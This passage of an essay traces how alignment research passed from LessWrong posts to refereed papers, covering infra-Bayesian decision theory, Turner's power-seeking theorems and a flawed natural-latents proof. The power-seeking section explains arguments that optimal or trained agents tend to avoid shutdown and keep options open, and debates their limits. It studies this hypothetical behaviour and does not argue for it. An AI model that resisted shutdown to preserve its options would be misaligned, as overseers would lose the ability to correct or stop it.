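Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent should plan to do that. If it also plans to say "tails" on heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, a worst case of 0.5. If it plans to say "heads" on heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, a worst case of 0.25. Before the toss, the better plan is therefore to say "tails" however the coin lands.

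Now the coin lands heads. An agent that considers only what can still happen sees that either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both worst cases are 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To avoid this, the agent has to remember what it would have earned in each environment had the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts added, the worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads".

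Appel and Kosoy therefore replaced each distribution with a pair consisting of a measure, whose total need not be 1, and a number for the value in branches that did not happen. They called the general form of these pairs sa-measures and used sets of them to build infradistributions, the theory's counterpart to probability distributions.

Appel and Kosoy also wanted to handle Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Ordinary hypotheses describe how the world responds to an agent's actions, but here it responds to what the agent would do. Their solution, the "Nirvana trick", uses one environment for each possible prediction and gives the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. An agent that takes only the closed box gets a million dollars if the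 predictor expected that and an infinite reward otherwise, so its worst case is a million, compared with a thousand for an agent that takes both. The worst case never involves a wrong prediction, so the agent behaves as if the predictor were infallible and takes only the closed box.

Readers tended to think the update rule was the main discovery. Kosoy corrected them in the comments on Abram Demski's *Job Offering*, a 2022 advertisement for someone to explain the theory. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, though Kosoy thought the newer formulation had some advantages. A referee who knew decision theory might have pointed out the earlier rule in 2020.

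### Traffic lights and the 2024 preprint

By early 2023 the theory had many definitions but few guarantees about how well an agent would perform. Kosoy's preprint *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a master's thesis, supplied such a guarantee. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. The courier's problem is a small example. In the preprint, each arm has an unknown credal set. Kosoy also describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks an arm and an opponent picks a distribution from that arm's set.

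*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), the abridged version published in a refereed journal, opens with the example of a city's traffic lights. In a simplified case, residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. The algorithm can learn the total but not the split, so it looks for light settings that work well under the worst split. Another example concerns a doctor adjusting doses for a patient who has one symptom that nobody knows how to predict.

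Kosoy proved that regret in the traffic example grows roughly as the square root of the number of days. Over 100 times as many days, total regret grows about tenfold, so average daily regret falls to about a tenth. The proof relies on hypotheses that fix an average exactly, like the total number of leisure trips. Kosoy found that the bounds are often poor when a hypothesis only sets a minimum for the average reward and the agent observes nothing but the reward.

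The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the paper in November 2024 and a revision in April 2025, and published the 75-page article in July. Eight months from submission to publication is quick for such a long mathematical paper.

### What the COLT paper proves

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, moved from one family of bandits to a general theory. On each of T rounds, an agent picks an action a, observes an outcome o and collects a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M, their word for a hypothesis, assigns to each action a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. The worst-case reward of an action is

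f_M(a) = the minimum, over distributions μ in M(a), of the expected value of r(a, o).

The regret of an algorithm π is

Reg(π, M, T) = the maximum, over environments θ consistent with M, of [T × max_a f_M(a) − the expected total reward of π in θ].

Regret is the maximum amount by which the algorithm's expected total can fall short of the total that someone who knew M could have guaranteed. For the courier under Clear, that guaranteed total is T × max_a f_M(a) = 100 × 0.6 = 60.

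The paper bounds this quantity with a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary models, which assign one distribution to each action. A sensible agent picks actions that either yield nearly as much reward as the best one or help it tell the models apart. The coefficient measures how much an agent can still lose per round while learning almost nothing, with a small number ε setting the limit on learning.

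Appel and Kosoy needed a one-way measure of distance for sets. If the courier estimates a 0.65 chance on the ring road, this estimate is no evidence against Clear, which allows any chance from 0.6 to 0.7. The distance from an estimate to a model is therefore zero if the estimate lies inside the model's set, and otherwise it is how far outside the set the estimate lies.

Their main upper bound, for an algorithm called E2D and a class H of models, is

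Reg(E2D, M, T) ≤ 2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here dec_ε(H) is the coefficient, β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how far they overestimate its rewards, and δ is the probability that a limit fails. Ordinary models need no separate α, because accurate predictions can't be far too optimistic. When the models are sets, a prediction can be consistent with the true model and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true model specifies only that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is always 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the model, but it overestimates the reward every time.

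The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever they conflict with the model. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true model, its bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market contains. That is impossible, so the errors must stay limited. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards, which limits α. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, β is at most ln(200,000), or about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

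The market idea comes partly from logical induction, a MIRI theory for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Appel and Kosoy cite a refereed 2017 conference paper on logical induction that Critch co-wrote.

### Where the bounds don't meet

An upper bound guarantees how well a particular algorithm does, and a lower bound limits how well any algorithm can do. If the two match, the best possible performance is known up to constants. Appel and Kosoy compare their upper and lower bounds for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink with ε, ignoring the contribution from estimation.

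| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret grows like | Lower bound on regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | no bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle row, the best achievable regret over a million rounds could be anywhere from 1,000 to about 32,000, ignoring constants. Foster and colleagues have upper and lower bounds for ordinary models that are much closer together.

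The bounds are still good enough to show which problems an agent can learn at all. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, so that average regret per round tends to zero. A problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and prediction errors grow more slowly than T, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

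They also improve on earlier bounds in two special cases. For the linear bandits of the 2024 preprint, the bound now scales with Z, the dimension of the class of models, instead of Z². For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, they prove a bound of about H√(S³AT), where T now counts episodes. The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grew like T^(2/3).

The new bound for reinforcement learning is an improvement only in very long runs. Adjusting for the two papers' different scaling of rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than the old one once T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that threshold is 40 million episodes.

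Appel and Kosoy also say in their abstract that they do not address computational efficiency. Their theorems bound how many rounds an agent needs, but not how much computation it must do in each round. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match the √T growth in the reinforcement learning case.

### The forum and conference versions side by side

| | Forum sequence, 2020 | COLT paper, 2025 |
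|---|---|---|
| Motivation | An advanced AI has to act in a world that contains it and that it cannot model exactly | A household robot, a self-driving car and a trading system face people and markets they cannot predict |
| Name of the approach | Infra-Bayesianism | Robust online decision making |
| Hypothesis | A set of sa-measures for each policy | A convex set of distributions for each action |
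| Whoever picks the worst case | "Murphy" | "Nature" |
| Nearest literature | Imprecise probability and logical induction | Foster and colleagues' coefficient, bandits and robust reinforcement learning |
| Main results | An update rule, a duality theorem and a treatment of predictors | Upper and lower bounds on regret |
| Proofs | Five companion posts | Appendices |

The COLT introduction keeps the central argument that the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an exact description would be hopelessly large. But the main text leaves out Newcomb's problem and the update rule, and it never uses the words "infra-Bayesian" or "alignment". The clearest sign of the paper's origins is in the acknowledgements, which list MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation among the funders.

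The evidence that the authors hid the theory's origins to get past referees is weak. They did use a different name for LessWrong readers, announcing the paper there in April 2025 as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". But Kosoy had already dropped "infra-Bayesian" from the title of the 2024 thesis for a mathematical reason. The thesis's guarantee holds for every hypothesis in the class and needs no prior probabilities, so the method is hardly Bayesian. The update rule was also unnecessary, because E2D treats a whole episode as a single choice of policy. In a 2022 comment under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy had already doubted the rule's importance, writing that good learning algorithms seemed to matter more in practice.

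Starting from a different literature probably did more to make the work publishable. A learning theorist who knows Foster's coefficient can see within a page what is new and how it compares with known results. The same reader would have needed days with the forum sequence to find out whether it contained anything interesting.

### The parts without referees

The COLT paper is not a refereed edition of the 2020 sequence. It proves different theorems in a simpler setting, and much of the programme still exists only as forum posts. *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, includes these parts:

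- The general theory of infradistributions, with the update rule in Appel and Kosoy's form (August 2020).
- The treatment of Newcomb's problem and similar cases, which Brittany Gelb took up again in December 2025 with a different formalism.
- The connection to domain theory, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists use to give meaning to programs (March 2021).
- Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains it (November 2021).
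- Infra-Bayesian logic, and a related language for building hypotheses about computations (2023).
- Infrafunctions and their use in robust optimisation (April 2023).

Physicalism is the most ambitious of these. Filan's second interview with Kosoy, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2022), covers its application to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. In Kosoy's framework, the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, including which computations the universe runs, and the agent's goals are also about which computations run.

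Infra-Bayesianism has a serious flaw that readers, not referees, have debated. The mathematics does not let the agent count any computation as worse than nothing, even a mind in pain. David Matolcsi argued in an April 2023 post that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to this restriction and that the restriction is a problem. Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory and says every known solution involves accepting something philosophically strange. A journal referee might well have accepted the theorems without raising the objection, because it concerns what the theory is for and not whether the proofs are right.

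### Who read the posts

The scores in LessWrong's index suggest that readers dropped off quickly. The opening post has 111 points and 62 comments. The next post, on the basic mathematics, has 41 points and 20 comments, and the one on decision theory has 22 points and 7 comments. The five posts of proofs, which LessWrong estimates would take about two and a half hours to read, have 8 points each and no comments. There is no visible sign that anyone checked the proofs, though people may have read them without commenting.

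Even specialists struggled to understand the theory. Shah wrote of having "finally understood this sequence enough to write a summary", and credited a podcast conversation, Filan (2021), in which Kosoy explained the theory seven months after the first post. Shah's summary still overstated how much of the contribution was reasoning with sets of distributions, and Kosoy had to point to the earlier literature.

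A year later, Demski, who works on agent foundations, wrote in the advertisement that several people had "bounced off" the write-ups and that nearly everyone might do the same. Demski had studied the first three posts carefully and still couldn't use the ideas with confidence. One commenter guessed that the sequence's purpose was to secure priority. Another, a mathematician, doubted that learning the theory was worth the time, but the advertisement led to a hire.

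Readers wanted explanations of the theory. The advertisement has 130 points and a beginners' video series from September 2022 has 140, both more than the opening post. Between January 2021 and September 2023, other people posted at least seven introductions. Yet in early 2023, a student who had spent more than three months on the theory with Kosoy as mentor reported that Kosoy estimated only three people in the world fully understood the sequence. The authors have since added a note to the opening post saying that its notation is obsolete and recommending Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

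### What the conference added

Publication at COLT did little to establish priority. The forum posts had already established who proposed the framework, and a preprint of the COLT paper was public by April 2025, before the conference met. The paper's abstract cites the bandit work as Kosoy (2024), using the date of that work's preprint, so an unrefereed version was enough for a citation in a refereed paper.

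Publication at COLT added some *certification*. The results and the ideas behind them take up about 13 of the paper's 83 pages, and nearly all the rest is proofs, which COLT's reviewers may skip. The journal article probably offers stronger assurance for its narrower theorems, but neither publication certifies the 2020 sequence.

The largest gains from publishing at COLT were a *CV line* and *significance* to learning theorists. Under rules like those at UCCS, only the COLT paper counts as a refereed publication. Acceptance also shows that specialists with no stake in alignment could find the results worth publishing. LessWrong readers said little about the results, and the announcement there has 80 points and four comments.

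It isn't yet clear whether researchers outside the group have built on either version. Nearly fifty later posts and comments link to the opening post, but they are all on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Elsewhere, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared Demski's advertisement with a discussion group for category theorists, and nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, has an entry called *infra-Bayesianism* that is a few sentences long and hasn't been revised since May 2023. Both show only that mathematicians had heard of the theory. Researchers have had less time to build on the COLT paper. A theorist who read it in July 2025 and spent six months extending it could have submitted the result to COLT in early 2026 at the earliest.

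## The power-seeking theorems: from forum posts to a NeurIPS paper

Alexander Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, put a claim about the dangers of AI in the title of a NeurIPS paper, whereas Appel and Kosoy left the word "alignment" out of the main text of their COLT paper. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in certain environments most possible goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Less than two years later, Turner described the forum post explaining this work as practically irrelevant to alignment.

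The theorems build on an argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008, that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and by 2019 well-known AI scientists were debating it in public. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already treated it formally, but they assumed that the agent's goals depend on resources. Turner wanted to derive the effect without that assumption.

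### How the claims shrank

Turner's first post on the theorems, in December 2019, was titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Turner later changed "Provably" to "Often Provably", then to "Often Robustly", and the post is now called "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs".

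The important change was the word "often". The original post claimed, without conditions, that optimal policies tend to seek power. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal one earns as much reward as possible. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah told Turner that the claim went beyond the mathematics, and Turner found that it rested partly on a misreading of one of the results. Turner amended the post and later added a counterexample, in which about 91 per cent of the reward functions drawn from a particular distribution favour a path to a dead end over a path that continues.

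The preprint changed even more. In an early version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner wrote that optimal farsighted agents "will usually acquire resources", and concluded that the optimal policies of most such agents acting in the real world are "malign". By June 2021 the claim about resources had become a conjecture. The paper's conclusion now includes the caveats that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that agents cannot see everything in many real tasks. Shah and Andrew Critch, who had both criticised earlier drafts, co-wrote the conference version, which had five authors.

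### Candy now or a choice later

The forum post explains the main idea with a small decision problem. An agent can take some candy, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Once it reaches one of these three outcomes, it stays there and receives that outcome's reward at every step.

Suppose the three rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution (IID). An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the final state with the highest reward. Each of the three final states has a 1/3 chance of being that state, and the agent reaches two of them by choosing "wait", so waiting is optimal with probability 2/3.

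An agent that cares less about the future has less reason to wait. Let γ, the discount rate, be the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and waiting also brings a reward of its own, the agent should wait when

candy < (1 − γ) × wait + γ × max(chocolate, hug).

The chance that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below a given value in that range equals that value. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of the right-hand side, which is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. This probability rises from 50 per cent for an agent that looks only one step ahead to about 67 per cent for a fully farsighted one.

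Turner measures power as the reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally, averaged over the goals it might have:

The POWER of a state s at discount factor γ is the average, over reward functions R, of (1 − γ) times the best discounted total of R from the next step onward.

For a farsighted agent, the power of the candy state is 1/2, the average of one uniform draw. The power of the waiting state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Waiting therefore leads to more power and is also optimal for most goals, although none of those goals rewards power for its own sake.

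Shutdown takes the place of the candy in the argument about AI. If shutdown is one of 1,000 final states, and the agent can reach all the others by staying on, shutdown is the best outcome for only one in 1,000 IID reward functions.

### Dropping the IID assumption

Turner acknowledged that the rewards in real goals aren't drawn independently. The 2021 paper replaced the assumption of independent draws with a symmetry argument that applies to any reward function.

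If the candy is worth 3, the chocolate 2 and the hug 1, taking the candy is optimal. But there are six ways to assign those numbers to the three states, and the candy gets the 3 in only two of them. Waiting is optimal in the other four. Swapping the values of the candy and the chocolate turns any assignment that makes taking the candy optimal into one that makes waiting optimal, so assignments of the first kind can never be in the majority.

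Turner and co-authors call the full set of such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. When they say that most reward functions favour one option over another, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second.

Their main theorem for farsighted agents compares two sets of long-run outcomes, such as final states or cycles the agent can repeat forever. Suppose some way of swapping states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one, and the remaining outcomes do not overlap with either set. Then, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. A companion result covers every discount rate, but requires one action to open up a step-by-step copy of everything the other makes possible. The paper describes the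 symmetries it needs for that result as hard to satisfy.

These results assume a finite environment that the agent can see completely, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves that more power does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In its example, one action leads to a state of power 3/4, from which the agent can reach three long-run outcomes. The other leads to a state of power 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. The action leading to less power is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because it is the more direct route to those two outcomes.

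### What reviewers and commenters contributed

NeurIPS did not accept the work on the first attempt. Turner told LessWrong readers that an earlier submission had received two extremely positive reviews and a very negative one, and that the negative reviewer had found real shortcomings. By then Turner had spent several hundred hours rewriting the paper and expected it to do well at a conference that year. That reviewer seems to have helped improve the paper, as Kosoy, Shah and Critch had.

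In a long review under the forum post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, praised the definition of power but argued that a plain MDP is a poor model of instrumental convergence, an objection that better proofs could not answer. An MDP treats the whole world as a single state with no parts, which makes it hard to say what a resource is or how two agents could compete for one. Wentworth suggested modelling the world as a network of variables in which only a few nearby quantities affect anything far away. Agents with different goals for distant parts of the network would then compete to control the same few quantities, much as players in a strategy game compete for money.

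Turner replied "You're right", and added that academic papers rarely receive reviews as good. But the NeurIPS paper still used MDPs. It can count the outcomes that remain available to an agent, but has no separate account of taking something away from somebody else.

Another commenter, Ofer, objected that it was hard to tell where the theorems applied. Ofer had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions, but found no simple description of the environments it covered. One of Ofer's examples was a car on a one-way street with five places to stop, the last of which represents shutdown. At each place the car can stay forever or drive on.

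With IID rewards, the first place has a 1/5 chance of being the best of the five, so a farsighted driver leaves it 80 per cent of the time, even though staying would keep every option open. Turner answered that the car ends in shutdown only 20 per cent of the time, so a driver would still avoid shutdown under most goals. Both were right about the mathematics, but the theorem concerns where the car ends up. It supports a conclusion about a single move only if the two moves lead to separate sets of outcomes. Turner conceded that the paper should have stated this condition.

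Ofer also questioned the Pac-Man example. The authors argue that most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, since death leads to one final screen and survival leaves thousands within reach. But if a ghost moves at random, a surviving player can't guarantee reaching any particular screen. The outcomes then no longer match exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply, although staying alive may still be the best plan for most goals.

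These exchanges took place before NeurIPS accepted the paper. Ofer advised against citing it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if a conference accepted it. Turner thought that warning had been useful for the 2019 version but was unnecessary now that the paper stated its limits carefully.

### From counting goals to trained AI systems

Counting reward functions gives a probability only with some assumption about which ones are likely. Shah gave the example of an agent choosing between a small shop that sells books and a supermarket that sells food and much else. For every reward function that favours books, a rearranged one favours food. But if we know that the agent's designers made it favour books, this is no reason to expect it to choose the supermarket.

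Turner's partial answer was that a program that computes the rearranged reward function needs only the original program plus instructions for the swap, so even a strong preference for simple goals can't rule out the power-seeking ones. But if the instructions take 20 bits, the power-seeking goals are guaranteed only about a millionth of the probability of the others. Turner later corrected the argument to allow for longer instructions in more complex environments, which weakens the guarantee further.

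Turner's objection of May 2023 was more basic. The forum post now opens with a notice calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, and the agent pursues it optimally. In practice, developers use reward during training to adjust a network's parameters. The resulting system need not value reward, and its behaviour is rarely optimal. Two networks trained with the same reward function could end up with different aims. Counting reward functions therefore doesn't show how many of the systems that training might produce would resist shutdown.

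Turner had already tried to move beyond optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), also published at NeurIPS, replaced optimality with retargetability, meaning roughly that changing the agent's reward or other settings can redirect its choices. The candy example shows why this can be enough, since an agent that always aimed for the second-best final state would also wait in four of the six arrangements. An agent that took the candy whatever the rewards were would not be retargetable, so the argument would not apply to it. Turner still recommends this paper as a more realistic treatment of reward.

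Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed training more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which came out a month before Turner's notice. They considered all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent had learned one of them. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of 1 and some other state a reward of 0. Swapping the two rewards gives a goal that fits the training data equally well, because neither state came up in training. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but under the swapped goal it can return to the other state for more reward. If it collects a reward of 1 there at every step and γ is 0.9, the total is worth 10. As γ rises, more states can outweigh shutdown, so the agent does better by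 avoiding shutdown under a larger share of the possible goals.

This is the best available reply to the complaint that the original theorems ignore training, but it answers only part of Turner's objection. Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training gives the agent a goal, and counting the goals that fit the data does not show which one training will favour. Training might consistently produce systems that accept shutdown, even if only a small minority of the systems that fit the data would do so.

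In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined these papers together and argued that they do not establish that AI may soon pose an existential risk. The argument for existential risk requires AI systems to disempower humanity permanently, which is far more than keeping options open. Turner had also noted in the forum post, as a limitation, that the results do not prove that power-seeking harms other agents.

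### Whether the theorem carried too much weight

Some readers gave the work more weight than its assumptions support. One LessWrong commenter welcomed the 2019 post as a formal answer to a previously informal debate, and another thought it made instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand outside scrutiny. Ofer said that an influential critic of AI safety arguments had taken an early version as a formalisation of the whole instrumental convergence thesis. The proofs deal mainly with keeping options open and avoiding final states, and do not show that agents will gather money, computers or any other specific resource.

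All of those reactions came before the NeurIPS paper, so refereeing can't have caused them. Turner expected acceptance to matter to sceptics, though, and planned to wait for the work to pass peer review before sending it to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who had argued against such fears in 2019. A sceptic could reasonably take acceptance as evidence that the mathematics was sound and new. But reviewers did not have to read the appendices containing the proofs, and they could accept a theorem about optimal agents without taking any view about trained ones.

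Researchers also dropped the conditions when they summarised the result in a sentence. The 2021 abstract states that certain symmetries are sufficient for power-seeking and that they exist in many environments. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, which was refereed at the same conference, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that in fully observable environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power. That sentence omits the symmetries, although the 2021 paper contains an example in which most reward functions favour the less powerful state.

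Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that the same result could be made to sound reassuring, since agents that tend to keep their options open also tend to avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied that every agent eventually uses up its options to get what it wants. That is a fair answer, but it relies on an assumption about what the agent wants, which the theorem does not provide.

The work earned Turner ordinary academic credit through two NeurIPS papers and material for a thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Researchers now mainly disagree about whether training tends to produce systems that seek power, rather than about whether the work is correct. They will need evidence from trained systems to settle this.

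Turner's later warning about the theorem appears on LessWrong, above a forum post, the form of publication that a tenure committee would be least likely to count. Readers who look up the theorem in its most citable forms will not find the warning. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings is still the one from 2021, and the latest arXiv version dates from January 2023, four months before Turner's warning.

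## Natural latents: proofs published and corrected on a forum

John Wentworth, who reviewed the power-seeking theorems on LessWrong, also publishes mathematics there. In August 2025, he and David Lorell posted a proof of a theorem that had held up their research for months. About eight weeks later, two readers showed that one step of the proof was false. The forum has posts about the prize money, the counterexample and the attempts to repair the proof.

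### A coin and two runs of flips

A latent variable is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 100 times, then another 100 times. Many heads in the first run are a reason to expect many in the second, because both runs depend on which kind of coin was drawn.

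The kind of coin is a natural latent for the two runs because it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once the kind of coin is known, the first run doesn't help predict the second. The second, redundancy, is that either run alone reveals almost everything about the coin that both would together. Guessing the kind from whether one run has more than 50 heads gives the wrong answer less than once in 10,000 tries. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* has a similar example, with a die in place of the coin and two runs of 1,000 rolls.

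In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Let I(A; B | C) be the average amount that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. For runs X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the errors are

mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁).

A latent can meet these conditions even if nobody could fully recover it from the flips. Suppose the mint gives each coin a random serial number that has no effect on how it lands. The kind of coin and the serial number, taken together, still meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets these looser conditions stochastic. A deterministic natural latent has to be almost completely predictable from either run, so the kind of coin qualifies only without the serial number.

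In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's latent variables must be a function of another's, if both agents make the same predictions about the world using different latents. For the exact case, suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the first agent's latent, and that the second agent's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given the first latent, the second must then be independent of itself, which is possible only if each value of the first latent fixes the value of the second. The first latent therefore determines the second.

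With stochastic latents the guarantee is weaker and needs extra assumptions. The forum announcement of *Natural Latents* described an earlier version that used them as "mediocre". Wentworth and Lorell had kept the stochastic definition because they feared that the stricter, deterministic one would rule out too many real cases. They could safely drop the stochastic definition if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart of similar accuracy. This is obvious for the coin, since one can ignore the serial number. When the conditions hold only approximately, there may be no part that can be cleanly discarded.

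### Two bounties

On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of this conjecture. On 6 May, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), they offered another $500 for a proof of a stronger conjecture, which concerned whether two variables always have a deterministic latent that captures everything any other redundant latent captures. A good enough solution would also have settled the first problem and earned $1,000 in total.

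For the second bounty, Wentworth and Lorell asked for errors that grew by no more than a small constant factor, such as 2 or 3, and required no more rigour than their own posts. They said they might divide the money among people who posted important intermediate steps, and might pay something for a counterexample if it ruled out any similar theorem. One reader sketched a possible counterexample in the comments but left a key step unproved.

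No outsider appears to have won either prize. In August, Wentworth and Lorell closed the first bounty with their own proof and added a note to the second post that they had claimed that bounty themselves.

### The August proof

The proof came in two posts. The first, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was published on 21 August 2025. Resampling a latent means discarding its value and drawing a new one using only X₂. In the coin example, someone looks at the second run, works out how likely each kind of coin is, and picks a label at random with those probabilities. Once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about the new label, so one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that if both redundancy errors were at most ε before resampling, the other error would be at most 9ε afterwards.

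The second post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), followed a day later. Its proof starts with a resampled latent and improves it until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Merging the values of the improved latent that lead to identical predictions then produces a deterministic latent. Wentworth told a commenter that the merging does not always work without the resampling step.

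They expected the theorem to underlie nearly all their later work on the subject and planned to largely abandon stochastic latents. Commenters congratulated them. One, who mentioned having read only the recap at the start, wrote a helpful summary with an example about foggy mirrors and goose pimples.

### Why resampling failed

The errors in these posts are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure the cost of predicting with a distribution Q when the true distribution is P:

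KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over outcomes x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The proof of the 9ε bound had three steps. The first replaced the latent with one that is blank most of the time. If it is blank 99 per cent of the time, every error shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. The second step approximated a tiny KL divergence by twice the square of the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The third step bounded the total distance covered by three moves. Each move is at most √(ε/2) long, so together they cover at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

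The second step is wrong. The approximation works when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome, but the blanking in the first step shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose one of two possible outcomes has probability 0.01 under P and 0.0001 under Q. The KL divergence is about 0.036 and the approximation gives 0.016, which is too small by a factor of 2.2. Dividing both probabilities by 100 makes the divergence tiny, but the approximation is still too small by the same factor.

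An invented example with two detectors shows that the theorem fails, as well as the proof. Detectors A and B both go off with a small probability b, B goes off alone with the same probability, and otherwise neither goes off. Let the latent be whether A went off. A determines the latent, so one redundancy error is zero. B leaves the latent uncertain only when B goes off, which happens with probability 2b, and the chance that A went off too is then one half. The other error is therefore 2b × ln 2, or about 1.39b.

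Resampling the label using B gives "no" if B is silent and a coin toss between "yes" and "no" if B went off. The new label can now be "yes" when A was silent. Given only that A was silent, the probability of "yes" is about b/2, but learning that B went off raises it to 1/2. KL divergence penalises such large ratios heavily, and the new error is about b × (½ ln(2/b) − 0.19).

If b is one in a trillion, that comes to about 14b, or ten times the original error, which breaks the limit of nine. Smaller values of b raise the multiple without limit, so no larger constant would save the theorem. (It assumes that every combination of values is possible, but giving the impossible ones here a probability far below b hardly changes the figures.)

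This example does not disprove the conjecture, because the original latent, a copy of A's reading, is already a good deterministic natural latent, and resampling made it worse.

### How two readers found the mistake

Jeremy Gillen commented early on that the first step of the resampling proof felt "like magic" and so seemed a little suspicious, though everything else made sense. He and Alfred Harwood then worked through the proofs as a project for Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent foundations group. As they recounted in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they had planned to try for the first bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before they began, so they decided to study the published proof and improve its bound instead. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

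Gillen and Harwood's first clue was a numerical search that produced errors above the supposed limit. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code, because by then they had checked the proof carefully and believed every step. The counterexamples put nearly all the probability on one outcome, where ordinary computer arithmetic can easily go wrong. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples before publishing and dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood repeated the calculation with much higher-precision software, and the result still exceeded the limit.

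They posted the counterexample and the faulty step in mid-October, in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Wentworth and Lorell started checking at once and reported their progress in numbered updates. At first they doubted that the problem with the approximation was fatal. By the second update they had found that the bound could fail by larger and larger factors. In the third they put the chance of a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory at over 80 per cent.

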